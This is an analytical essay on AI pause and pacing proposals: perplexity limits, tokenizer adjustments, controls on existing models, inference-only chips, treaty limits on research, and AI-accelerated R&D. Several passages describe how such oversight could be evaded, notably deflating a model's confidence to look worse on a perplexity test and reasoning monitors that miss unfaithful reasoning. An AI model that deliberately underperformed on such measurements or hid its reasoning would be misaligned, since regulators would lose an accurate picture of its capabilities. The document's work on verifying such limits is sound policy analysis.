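The last row is an extrapolation, and Pachocki writes that he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be. He asks that by the time anyone first uses a model in that range, developers have agreed on how to evaluate such models and had critics attack their safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Separately, he asks developers to promise not to cross a common limit until they reach an agreed milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. He set no first limit and no date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes. Altman supported the proposal and called for the industry to agree on common limits, according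 to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

Pachocki argues that pretraining progress will stay informative for longer than most benchmarks. By the time of GPT-4, models had largely mastered the tests that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, while the same kind of prediction score applies to all of these models. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally and quoted in the blogger thezvi's commentary on the proposal, gave another reason to prefer perplexity to compute alone. He thinks more efficient use of compute accounts for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

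Unlike with a compute cap, a developer learns the exact score only once training is under way. It could measure the model at intervals and stop when the score reached the limit, but by then it would already have a model at the limit. A compute estimate would still be useful for deciding which runs to check this way.

### What the score can tell regulators

Nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at a given score, and Pachocki says this was true of the capabilities OpenAI has already seen. That uncertainty makes it hard to choose a limit for a particular danger, although the score might still work as a general warning that a model is substantially more advanced than the last one.

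thezvi doubts how much the score explains even afterwards. Many things about OpenAI's models were improving at once, so the fact that mathematical results appeared at around 0.76 does not show that the lower score caused them. He still thinks the metric is useful and wants other companies to publish theirs.

The significance of a given improvement also depends on the lowest possible score, or floor, which is unknown. Even an ideal model would make errors because some text is unpredictable. If the floor on OpenAI's test text were 0.60, going from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same step would remove only a fifth. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger jumps in intelligence as models approach the floor, so limits spaced at equal intervals would become less cautious over time.

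A model's score on OpenAI's own code may be weak evidence of its ability in other subjects. Pachocki notes that skill at predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, because of what they trained on. Smith, Richardson, Dodge and their co-authors (2023) had already built a benchmark covering 546 areas of English and code, to avoid assuming that a model's score on one kind of text carries over to others. A common limit would need a similarly broad test. Otherwise, a developer could stay under the limit with a model that predicts code badly but biology papers well.

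*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the model with lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. Suppose two models each make four yes-or-no predictions. Model A always gives the right answer a probability of 49 per cent, so its preferred answer is wrong every time. Model B gives the right answer a probability of 90 per cent three times and 0.1 per cent once. B is right in three cases out of four, but its one confident mistake raises its average log loss (the logarithm of perplexity) to about 1.81, compared with 0.71 for A.

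This gives companies a way to cheat. They normally try to lower perplexity, but a company near an agreed limit would want its model to look worse. It could raise the model's perplexity by making its probabilities less confident without changing which token is most likely, so many of the model's answers would stay the same.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on a post about the proposal, thinks it is surely easy to worsen perplexity while barely harming the abilities a company cares about. Davidmanheim, who wrote the post, agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known test would be simple, but thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives. Both could be right, depending on what an outside examiner can access. An examiner with the weights could correct for artificially low confidence and test the model on secret texts, which would be impossible with only the company's reported number.

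### Comparing companies that use different tokens

Log-perplexity is an average per token, but companies use different methods, called tokenizers, to divide text into tokens. A tokenizer that splits the same text into more tokens gives a lower average for the same total error.

Suppose two models read the same 5,000-byte text and each makes a total error of 1,000. (A byte is a fixed unit of stored text, and an ordinary English letter takes up one.)

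| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Total error | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens | 1,250 | 1,500 |
| Log-perplexity per token | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Error per byte | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The models predict the text equally well, but B appears to have passed the range in which Pachocki expects new capabilities. The 0.13 gap between them is larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the industry set a limit of 0.70 without correcting for this, B would have to stop when its total error fell to 1,050, but A could continue to 875.

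Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. Davidmanheim accepted that Pachocki's wording allows for an adjustment, but objected that a good-faith attempt at a common rule should not leave competitors to explain why it needs changing to be fair.

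Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The figures are comparable because the two companies use the same tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested that companies with different tokenizers might need to report bits per byte. This is the total error divided by the number of bytes and then by ln 2, which converts natural units into bits. Both models score about 0.29 bits per byte.

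Measuring by the byte removes the unfair advantage or disadvantage from the tokenizer. Drafters would still need to fix several other conditions:

- **The text.** One company may have trained on material much closer to the test than another did, and its model would then score better without being more capable in general.
- **The context.** A model can usually predict a token better if it can read more of the preceding text, so every model needs the same amount.
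- **Secrecy.** If the text becomes public, models may memorise it. If only one company holds it, the others have to trust that company.

The last condition suggests that an independent body should hold the texts and run the tests. Suleyman said that Microsoft's access to OpenAI's test set was a special case and that the industry would need different ones.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer after GPT-4, and thezvi reports a concern that the company's published figures may not correct for this. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph could be partly an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts that, but adds that OpenAI acknowledges having only a small amount of test data. These uncertainties would matter more for deciding whether a company at 0.71 may keep training when the limit is 0.70 than for tracking a trend.

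### What a pretraining limit misses

According to thezvi, OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception.

If developers had agreed in 2023 to a perplexity limit slightly below GPT-4's score, OpenAI could have built models close to GPT-5.2 without breaking it. The limit would have restricted the company much more from GPT-5.3 onwards, when its pretraining began to improve again.

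Pachocki thinks pretraining creates a model's underlying abilities, while later techniques, including step-by-step reasoning, draw them out. Even if he is right, a pause has to address the abilities developers can actually use.

Compute caps and perplexity limits have different gaps:

| Change made by a developer | Compute cap | Perplexity limit |
|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining run with the same methods | Restricts it | Restricts it if the score passes the limit |
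| Better pretraining methods with the same compute | Does not restrict it | Restricts it if the score passes the limit |
| More reinforcement learning on an existing model | Restricts it if the count includes post-training | Does not restrict it |
| Longer reasoning before each answer | Does not restrict it | Does not restrict it |

A compute cap and a perplexity measure could work together because they have different gaps. A compute cap that included post-training would limit reinforcement learning and help inspectors know where to look. Perplexity would show when better methods had made the cap too generous. If a developer matched an earlier perplexity score with a tenth of the compute, the panel that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose could cut the cap to a tenth. This combination would still miss gains from longer reasoning, which can be detected only by testing the finished system.

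Stein-Perlman thinks perplexity is a poor basis for slowing development, partly because companies would keep accumulating better algorithms, a problem Alaga and Schuett also saw in a pause that exempts research. He prefers capping the compute companies may use. Davidmanheim agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is "fundamentally insufficient" and would first stop all training until developers had agreed on rules.

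### OpenAI's "evolving limit"

In October 2026, a month before Pachocki's post, Altman told OpenAI staff about three proposals for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Inc. Russia, relaying that report, describes them in more detail. One would create an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect AI systems and track the use of computing power and energy. Another would merge the leading labs or place them under one organisation, which Altman called the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In the last, which Altman reportedly mentioned for completeness, a single company would gain so much economic power from self-improving AI that it could deprive its rivals of computing power.

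These options concern who would control AI development, and none specifies how large a training run may be. A compute cap would fit best with the international body, which would already be tracking the necessary information. Altman also complained to staff that there were few proposals for a "speed limit" on AI and almost none that would work. According to a post by The Information, reproduced in Jagran Josh's *What are Three Paths Outlined by Sam Altman for Safe AI Development?*, OpenAI had an internal effort called "pacing 2.0" to set limits on AI systems that can continuously improve themselves.

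On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a passage quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, they write that even if an AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The limits could change as confidence in safety techniques increases and "as human capabilities grow".

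Their other principle is that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They consider perplexity, combined with other evaluations, the most promising basis for these thresholds and describe perplexity as their closest approximation of a model's IQ, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

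The two principles could lead to different decisions about the same model. A developer with excellent safeguards might satisfy the threshold rule even though its model exceeded human ability by more than society would accept. Altman wrote that monitoring and alignment will limit progress in the near term, but that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. Technical evidence can inform that decision but isn't enough to settle it.

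Perplexity is also an awkward measure of intelligence relative to people, because someone would still have to find out how models at each score compare with humans at work that matters. The phrase "human capabilities" needs a definition too. If it includes what people can do with AI assistance, each new model could raise the limit for the next one.

Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. He expects the limits to rise over time. A compute cap would have to fall over time just to hold capabilities constant, so if regulators used one to enforce an evolving limit, even a cap left unchanged for several years could allow a considerable increase in capability.

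## Models that already exist: release, internal use and stored weights

A pause needs separate terms for models that developers have already trained, because caps on training compute and perplexity restrict only future models. Some existing models can write software, help with AI research and break into computer systems.

### What a pause can require of a trained model

Drafters have at least seven options and can combine several of them for the same model.

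| Requirement | Risk it reduces | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Continued sale | None directly; customers keep their service | Misuse, theft, internal use, steady improvement through updates |
| Sale without upgrades | New abilities reaching customers through updates | Misuse of present abilities, theft, internal use |
| No new release | Public misuse of models still inside the company | Internal use, theft, accidents during testing |
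| No internal use | The model helping to build its successor | Misuse by customers if the model is on sale, theft |
| Withdrawal from users | Misuse through the company's own service | Internal use, theft, copies that people have downloaded |
| Secured storage | Everyday use and most accidents | Theft, a quick return to use |
| Deletion | Use or theft of the deleted copies | Hidden copies, retraining with the same methods |

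Drafters of a rule that freezes upgrades would first have to define what counts as an upgrade. A company that discovers a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards, may fix it with further training that also makes the model more capable. The rule could allow such fixes if the company runs the same capability tests before and after each one.

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Claude Fable 5 model. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* recounts that Anthropic launched the model on a Tuesday and had taken it offline by Friday. The Commerce Department had sent the company a private letter restricting foreigners' access to the model, apparently because of a jailbreak. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Anthropic could comply only by disabling its most capable models for everyone. The company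 noted that people could already reproduce the flagged vulnerability in rival systems.

A government can cut off users very quickly when a model runs on its developer's servers. This achieves little if they can get the same help from a competitor, so a coordinated pause would have to withdraw every model with the dangerous ability at about the same time.

OpenAI chose secured storage for a prototype involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The company said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). A company that holds the only key can restore a stored model at any time. Under a coordinated pause, the company and an outside body could each hold part of the key so that neither could decrypt the model alone, but this would work only if nobody had already made another copy.

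Deletion is also hard to verify. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once other states know that a model exists, its owner may be unable to prove to them that it has deleted every copy. Deletion also destroys a model that researchers might want to study before the pause ends. For a temporary stop, storage with a divided key offers similar assurance and preserves the model.

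### Why a stop on releases leaves internal use

A developer barred from releasing its strongest model can still use it to help build the next one, for instance to generate training data. OpenAI called off the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but even a shelved model like this can remain useful to its developer.

A ban on releases may cover little, as the Hugging Face attack shows. OpenAI said the prototype involved was for internal research only and that it had never intended to release it, so a release ban would not have applied to it before or after the attack.

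ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count longer delays before release as pacing, because capabilities inside the companies grow as fast as before. But it says such delays might help the US keep its lead. Chinese developers learn from US models in several ways, including distillation (training one model on another's outputs). If US companies held each model back for six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the US so closely.

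Restricting only the release of models could appeal to a government, but outsiders would then know less about the strongest models, since they learn much of what a model can do by using it. Meanwhile, the developers' own research would continue at full speed.

The AI Futures Project's rule that all compute must go to outside customers would end internal use, but the group regards it as a stopgap until measures exist that allow training to resume. A less drastic rule would let staff use a new model for research only after a waiting period.

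A rule on internal use needs a way to tell a company's internal work from serving customers, because the chips perform similar operations in both cases. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company keep a database of all its computing. Each entry would record a job's chip hours, which model ran, who ran it, and whether the job was research, internal inference or inference for a customer. In their example, capabilities research takes 66 per cent of a company's compute without pacing. With pacing, it takes 20 per cent, and 51 per cent goes to serving customers.

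Dean and Larsen do not think these logs alone would be reliable if a company were determined to cheat, but they argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. An error of that size may be small enough to show that a company has slowed down, but it is too large to enforce a complete ban on internal use. If the error were 6 per cent of total compute, a company with 500,000 chips could hide the work of 30,000, enough to run many copies of a model for its researchers.

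Human inspectors could catch some violations that don't show up in the logs. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes giving US and Chinese inspectors broad physical access to frontier companies and letting them read internal messages and work records. An inspector who reads staff messages could notice that a team is using a forbidden model to do its research, even if the job is labelled as something else in the chip records. However, each country's inspectors would also see much of what the other's companies know.

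A regulator also has to know that an unreleased model exists before it can order anyone to stop using it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from US Representatives Trahan and Obernolte, would require developers to report on the risks of internal use and would create an emergency shutdown power, according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. The reporting requirement alone would not stop anyone from using a model.

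### Stolen and published weights

A model that has been stored or banned from use is still a file that someone could steal. A thief could copy a terabyte in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for an office connection.

A pause makes stored model weights more valuable to steal. Normally, a stolen model falls behind newer ones within months. During a pause it stays at the frontier, and a thief who ignores the pause can keep improving it. Security requirements for stored weights therefore need to start when the pause does and cover models that the developer has withdrawn or never released.

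A website can stop new downloads of published weights, but people who already have copies can keep running them and train them further. Barnett considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. A pause can restrict the use of existing copies only by controlling the chips they run on. It can still ban new open releases, but the ban may need to start before the rest of the pause, because a company that expects a pause could publish its weights first.

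### How developers can improve old weights

If a pause stops only pretraining, developers can still improve an existing model by training it further, giving it better tools or letting it compute for longer before it answers. OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, which thezvi attributed almost entirely to post-training and reasoning, suggests how large the gains can be.

A developer can make an existing model more capable without changing its weights, for example by connecting it to a search engine, letting it run the code it writes, giving it a file in which to keep notes, or having several copies check each other's work. A rule that only forbids training would allow all of this.

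More computation can also turn an unreliable ability into a dependable one. Suppose a model solves a certain programming problem in 5 per cent of attempts, and an automatic test can recognise a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has about a 40 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, and about a 92 per cent chance in fifty. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the actual gains would be smaller. Making repeated attempts also requires a reliable test for success, and it doesn't help with problems the model can never solve. But a company with plenty of chips and no permission to train would have a strong reason to do it.

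*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that as inference becomes a more efficient substitute for training, regulators will have to rely more on hardware controls, which are harder to evade. Barnett adds that the problem is more manageable if dangerous results require a great deal of inference, because only large clusters could then produce them, and inspectors might already be monitoring those.

Voluntary pauses have the same gap. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that pauses alone by stopping its frontier training runs, and possibly its small-scale capabilities research, and moving the staff to alignment and product work. This would be much less disruptive than sending people home. However, product teams build tools for models and often improve the models' performance on customers' tasks. Irving wants the company to define its own pause at first, so the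 company could classify a good deal of capability improvement as product work.

Drafters who want capabilities to stay level would have to freeze every part of a system, including its weights, its tools and the maximum computation per task, though they could allow changes that leave test results about the same. A pause meant only to prevent a large jump in capabilities could tolerate smaller gains from changes to these parts for a few months, but over several years those gains might add up to a large jump.

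### When controls have to reach inference

Most proposals, including the 2023 open letter and the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, let people keep using existing models. Alaga and Schuett, however, wanted developers to restrict access to released models similar to one that had failed a safety test.

Scher and colleagues could be permissive because they want the halt to come before anyone builds an AI that can automate AI research. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, one of the treaty's drafters, examined what happens if the halt comes later. He calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe directly or substantially help to develop another model that could, or if someone could modify it to do either.

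Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. Inspectors looking for a forbidden training run can concentrate on large data centres. To stop people from running an existing model, they must look for much smaller sites.

The treaty allows anyone to keep 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 have 1,280 gigabytes, enough to hold the one-terabyte weights of a top open model. A cluster much too small for a prohibited training run could therefore run a very capable model. If that model were catastrophically dangerous, governments would have to lower the limit and monitor far more owners.

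They would also have to check what the monitored chips were doing. Barnett writes that inspectors can either look for forbidden uses, such as designing a biological weapon or doing AI research, or confirm that the chips run only approved, non-dangerous models.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers detecting forbidden research by running automatic classifiers on all of a model's inputs and outputs, including tool use. The classifiers would work only on monitored chips, and inference needs few chips, so the method would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster. Some developers already monitor a model's written reasoning for misuse. *Beyond Training* rates this as adequate against users of low or medium capability but not against more capable ones, partly because the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

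Confirming which model is running may be closer to practical use. Some chips and cloud services have a sealed area that can produce a signed record of the software inside it. *Beyond Training* expects such records to be available for inference in the near term, but providers do not yet offer them through the interfaces customers use to run models.

If inspectors trusted none of these methods, governments could disconnect the chips from power and let rival states confirm this. Barnett treats this as a last resort because it would end the economic benefits of existing models along with the risk.

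He concludes that governments should preserve the option to pause before they are sure they need it, because they may not recognise when it becomes too late for a pause to work. He classes weaker chip monitoring as reversible and the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse. His worst category, almost impossible to reverse, includes developing a catastrophically dangerous model, even if the developer never releases it.

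*AI breakout time* makes a related case against simply freezing development at the current frontier. It would base the limit on how long a skilled team would need to break out of the pause and reach dangerous capabilities. Existing models, including those used only by their developer, shorten that time by speeding up work on their successors. The later a pause begins, the less time governments have to respond to a violation.

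Barnett's argument is strongest for a model that can do serious harm as a single copy, such as one able to guide someone through making a weapon. It is weaker for AI research, where one copy on sixteen chips would accomplish much less than the thousands of copies a large company can run. Inspectors could still find and limit large installations, so a late pause might still do some good, though less than an earlier one.

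Barnett also assumes that existing models are not catastrophically dangerous. This assumption is hard to maintain for long, because his definition of that term includes models that people could modify to help develop dangerous successors. In July 2026, employees of frontier companies said their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. A treaty that exempts "existing models" could exempt a dangerous one trained during the negotiations. It would be safer to exempt models by name after testing them, or to set a cut-off date before the talks begin.

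### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a way to keep existing models running for about ten years while making new frontier models very hard to train. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday call this a "hardwired pause" in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, because the chips would enforce much of it.

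To train a model, a chip must calculate and store changes to the weights. Running the model does not require this, so a manufacturer can design a chip that runs models quickly but is impractical for training. The most extreme design builds an approved model's weights into the circuits, where nobody can change them.

The pause would proceed in stages:

1. Manufacturers stop making chips that can train frontier models.
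2. Governments register the existing training-capable chips and check that nobody is using them for forbidden training.
3. Manufacturers increase production of inference-only chips, which could accept only models that have passed a safety standard.
4. As the new chips become available, owners phase out the old ones.

Some training could continue at internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers would use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work, according to the English version of the article in Mint.

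Phasing out the old chips addresses a problem that *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) identifies in pauses that let computing power keep growing. A country that secretly breaks such a pause can catch up with the frozen frontier more quickly each year, because it has more computing power to divert. If the stock of training-capable chips doubled every year, 1 per cent of the stock after five years would equal 32 per cent of the original stock. Under the hardwired pause, most growth would be in chips of little use for training.

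The proposal depends on controlling chip production, and independent work supports that part. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that one company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print advanced chips, and that only three companies make high-bandwidth memory. It finds that governments could feasibly track new chips or, in the worst case, halt production, and that nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips.

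The chips people already own are a harder problem. Fithian, a statistician, told Nautilus in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that chips leave long paper trails because they are expensive and businesses declare them to reduce their taxes. He also argued that cheating would matter only on an enormous scale. Training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, which would be difficult to disguise.

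### Technical objections to the hardwired pause

The size of a forbidden training run protects the pause only while training remains inefficient. Suppose that repeating Astra's training takes 100,000 chips today. If chip speed and the length of the run stay the same, better methods would reduce the number as follows:

| Annual efficiency gain | Chips needed after 5 years | Chips needed after 10 years |
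|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | about 13,200 | about 1,700 |
| 2× | about 3,100 | about 100 |
| 3× | about 400 | about 2 |

A hundred chips would cost about $3 million at 2025 H100 prices. Barnett cites estimates that past efficiency gains ranged from threefold to sixtyfold a year. A pause would probably slow that progress. A developer who broke the pause only to match Astra would gain little, because others could already use a model that capable. A run ten times larger would still need ten times as many chips.

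Even so, a ten-year pause looks plausible only if efficiency improves much more slowly than it has in the past, or if governments find nearly all of the old chips. Eichengreen and his co-authors acknowledge both conditions in Mint, writing that the length of the pause depends partly on training efficiency and that countries might not sustain it without a sufficiently comprehensive census of existing chips. A commenter on *Is a pause enforceable* quotes a warning that even at 100,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors cannot rule out hidden facilities with full confidence. The commenter adds that allowing inference makes monitoring harder, because busy chips are no longer suspicious in themselves.

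That matters most in the early years, when the existing chips are still serving customers and inspectors have to confirm that they are not training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* sets a demanding standard for this, and asks for at least one of three safeguards:

- **Accounting for the chips' work.** The owner proves what more than 95 per cent of the computation was for, or shows that approved work filled the chips' memory.
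- **Frequent memory wipes.** The operator clears the memory every few minutes, which destroys the partial results that a training run has to keep.
- **Repeating the calculations.** Inspectors rerun outputs to check that they came from the approved model, and do so well enough to leave less than 0.01 per cent of the capacity for smuggling out other data.

The post's author knew of no prototype that met any of these thresholds. Fithian agrees that the tools will take time to become reliable, but replies that they don't have to detect small violations at first, because only a huge one would advance the frontier. This is reasonable for the first few years, but efficiency gains meanwhile make smaller violations meaningful, so the phase-out has to outpace them.

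Capabilities could also keep rising without any training. Manufacturers would keep making fast inference chips for a decade, and companies could use them to give approved models far more computation per task. Existing models could help researchers find better training methods. Holliday, a philosopher and co-author, told Nautilus that a model running on inference-only chips could not train its own successor, which would rule out that form of self-improvement. But a better method discovered on those chips would still help anyone with hidden training chips, and everyone once the pause ended.

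If an inference-only chip has the model's weights built into its circuits, a company cannot retrain the model to fix a jailbreak like the one that apparently led to the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5. It could add filters around the model, but withdrawing the model would mean scrapping the chips. A chip that accepts any model on an approved list avoids this problem. Companies would also have a reason to seek approval for improved versions, so whoever controls the list would decide how much capabilities can grow.

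*Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) cautions against relying mainly on systems that show chips are running approved models. The alternative, verifying that training stays within agreed limits, for instance on compute, is arguably harder technically but would let some training continue, including work to make models safer. The scientific preserves would meet part of the need for such training. They would also have to supply most of the evidence for lifting the pause. Once the older chips were gone, developers could not resume frontier training outside the preserves until manufacturers had made new chips.

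## Limits on research by people and by AI systems

Researchers can still look for better methods during a pause that stops new training runs, or even one that phases out the chips needed for them. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues therefore restricts research as well as training. They accept that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that a compute cap alone would not stop capabilities from rising.

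Scher and colleagues see three dangers in continued research. One is that algorithms gradually improve, by their estimate about threefold a year, which weakens a fixed cap. Eventually, ordinary home computers could train dangerous models. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

Progress can also come in sudden jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold on its own, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. Governments can see the treaty weakening when progress is gradual, but a jump could come with little warning.

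The third danger is AI built on something other than deep learning, the neural-network approach behind current models. Scher and colleagues expect such systems to need far less computing power, so controls on chips would not contain them. This is their most speculative concern, and the draft allows restrictions on other approaches, such as brain-inspired AI, only if they begin to look likely to lead to superintelligence.

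### What the treaty would forbid

The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its capabilities towards superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the computation needed to get there
- methods for training across scattered chips outside monitored facilities, or for evading the compute thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
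- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

More efficient chips are on the list partly because they use less electricity, which makes a data centre easier to hide. Unless the authorities made an exception, this rule would conflict with the hardwired pause, which requires manufacturers to design fast inference-only chips.

A research division within the treaty's technical body would classify restricted work as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled work if they let the division review and monitor it. They would have to stop prohibited work, and nobody could fund, host, teach or publish it. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

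The treaty text covers "significant" gains in capability and "dramatic" savings in computation, but the commentary published with it says the ban must cover all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train. Small improvements compound. Twenty-three 5 per cent gains in efficiency, none of them dramatic, would together triple it. To stop gradual progress, the authorities would have to use the broader wording, which covers much of ordinary machine-learning research.

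### Three experiments near the boundary

Suppose a university team finds a training method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation, and tests it only on a small language model, in a run well below the size that needs approval. The compute rules would allow the experiment, but the research rules would restrict it under the wording of both the text and the commentary. If the method saved only 5 per cent of the computation, the text would probably allow it and the commentary would not. A team that developed the same method for reading medical scans might claim the exemption for applications, so reviewers would have to judge whether the method would also work on general-purpose models.

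Interpretability experiments study how a model works internally. For example, researchers might record the activity inside an existing large model to learn what happens when it gives a false answer. The research rules allow this because the researchers do not train a new model or improve the old one. However, the experiment might reveal that half of the model's calculations are unnecessary, which could make future models much cheaper to train. The draft requires each country to set up a secure system for reporting and containing such accidental discoveries. If the experiment needed a new model above the training cap, the cap would block it regardless of its purpose.

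The hardest case is a reinforcement learning technique that rewards a model for following instructions exactly. The model becomes more obedient, and it also completes more programming tasks because it stops skipping parts of the request. The treaty judges research by its effect on capabilities, and its article on research has no exemption for safety work. A significant gain in capabilities would therefore bring the technique under the restrictions, even if its inventors only wanted a more obedient model.

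An exemption based on the researchers' purpose would be easy to abuse, since many improvements have some plausible safety benefit. It would be better to classify a technique that improves both safety and capability as controlled. The team could test it on small models and measure both effects. Reviewers could then allow wider use if the capability gain stayed below a set amount, similar to the cap that Alaga and Schuett suggested for safety work. This would sometimes delay a technique that makes models safer.

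### How governments would enforce the ban

Each country would assign an agency to explain the rules, impose penalties and keep in touch with researchers whose work is close to the restricted areas. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

US and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research and track where they work. They would also place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies. People who reported violations could receive asylum, and non-disclosure agreements could not stop them from speaking.

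The plan depends on the field being small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. A broader definition of the field would include many more people, since about 70,000 attend the top AI conferences and the main AI hardware companies employ around a million. For hardware, Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring companies instead of individuals.

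Chip inspectors could also help detect restricted research. Developers of medium-sized models would have to use approved training methods, so if inspectors found an unfamiliar method, it would be evidence that someone had done restricted research. The drafters acknowledge that a few people working on another kind of AI with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

### Objections to restricting research

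Governments seldom forbid people to investigate a scientific question. Scher and colleagues say their proposed ban on AI research should be narrow, with negligible effects outside AI, even if it has to be "somewhat broad within AI". They cite as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private researcher produced it. The precedent is legally uncertain because the Supreme Court never decided whether the law violates free speech. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a publication from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Court could rule. Nuclear secrecy also began when governments held most of the relevant knowledge, whereas private companies already have much of the knowledge about AI.

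Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse its power to track researchers, and suggest narrow authority, international control and transparency as safeguards. But they think unrestricted development carries a greater risk of authoritarianism, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

To deal with vague boundaries, they propose letting the research division rule on individual questions and revise the categories as the field changes. This would help a team that asks in advance, but a later revision could make its project illegal halfway through. Written approvals valid for a fixed period would reduce that problem but slow the response to a sudden discovery.

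A ban on publishing dangerous results also keeps them from independent scientists who might find mistakes in them or learn how to make models safer. Under the draft, the technical body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China, so the two governments could check its conclusions, but the public would have to take them on trust.

A research ban could also hold back the safety work that a pause is meant to make time for. Some people expect AI systems to automate alignment research, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work if developers were far more careful than they are now, but call it an irresponsible gamble. Early systems may be unable to solve the problem, and more capable ones are more dangerous to build. Researchers would also need to be able to trust or control the systems doing the work. These are good reasons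 not to rely on automated safety research, but they don't explain how people would test safety methods for stronger models without building those models.

### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

When Scher and colleagues drafted the treaty in 2025, they thought it was not obvious that existing models could contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption now looks weaker. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees.

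METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9-fold (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

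METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of it (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). If both central estimates are right, Anthropic would be progressing at only about 1.2 times its old pace without that assistance. A limit on training compute would therefore leave an important source of progress in place.

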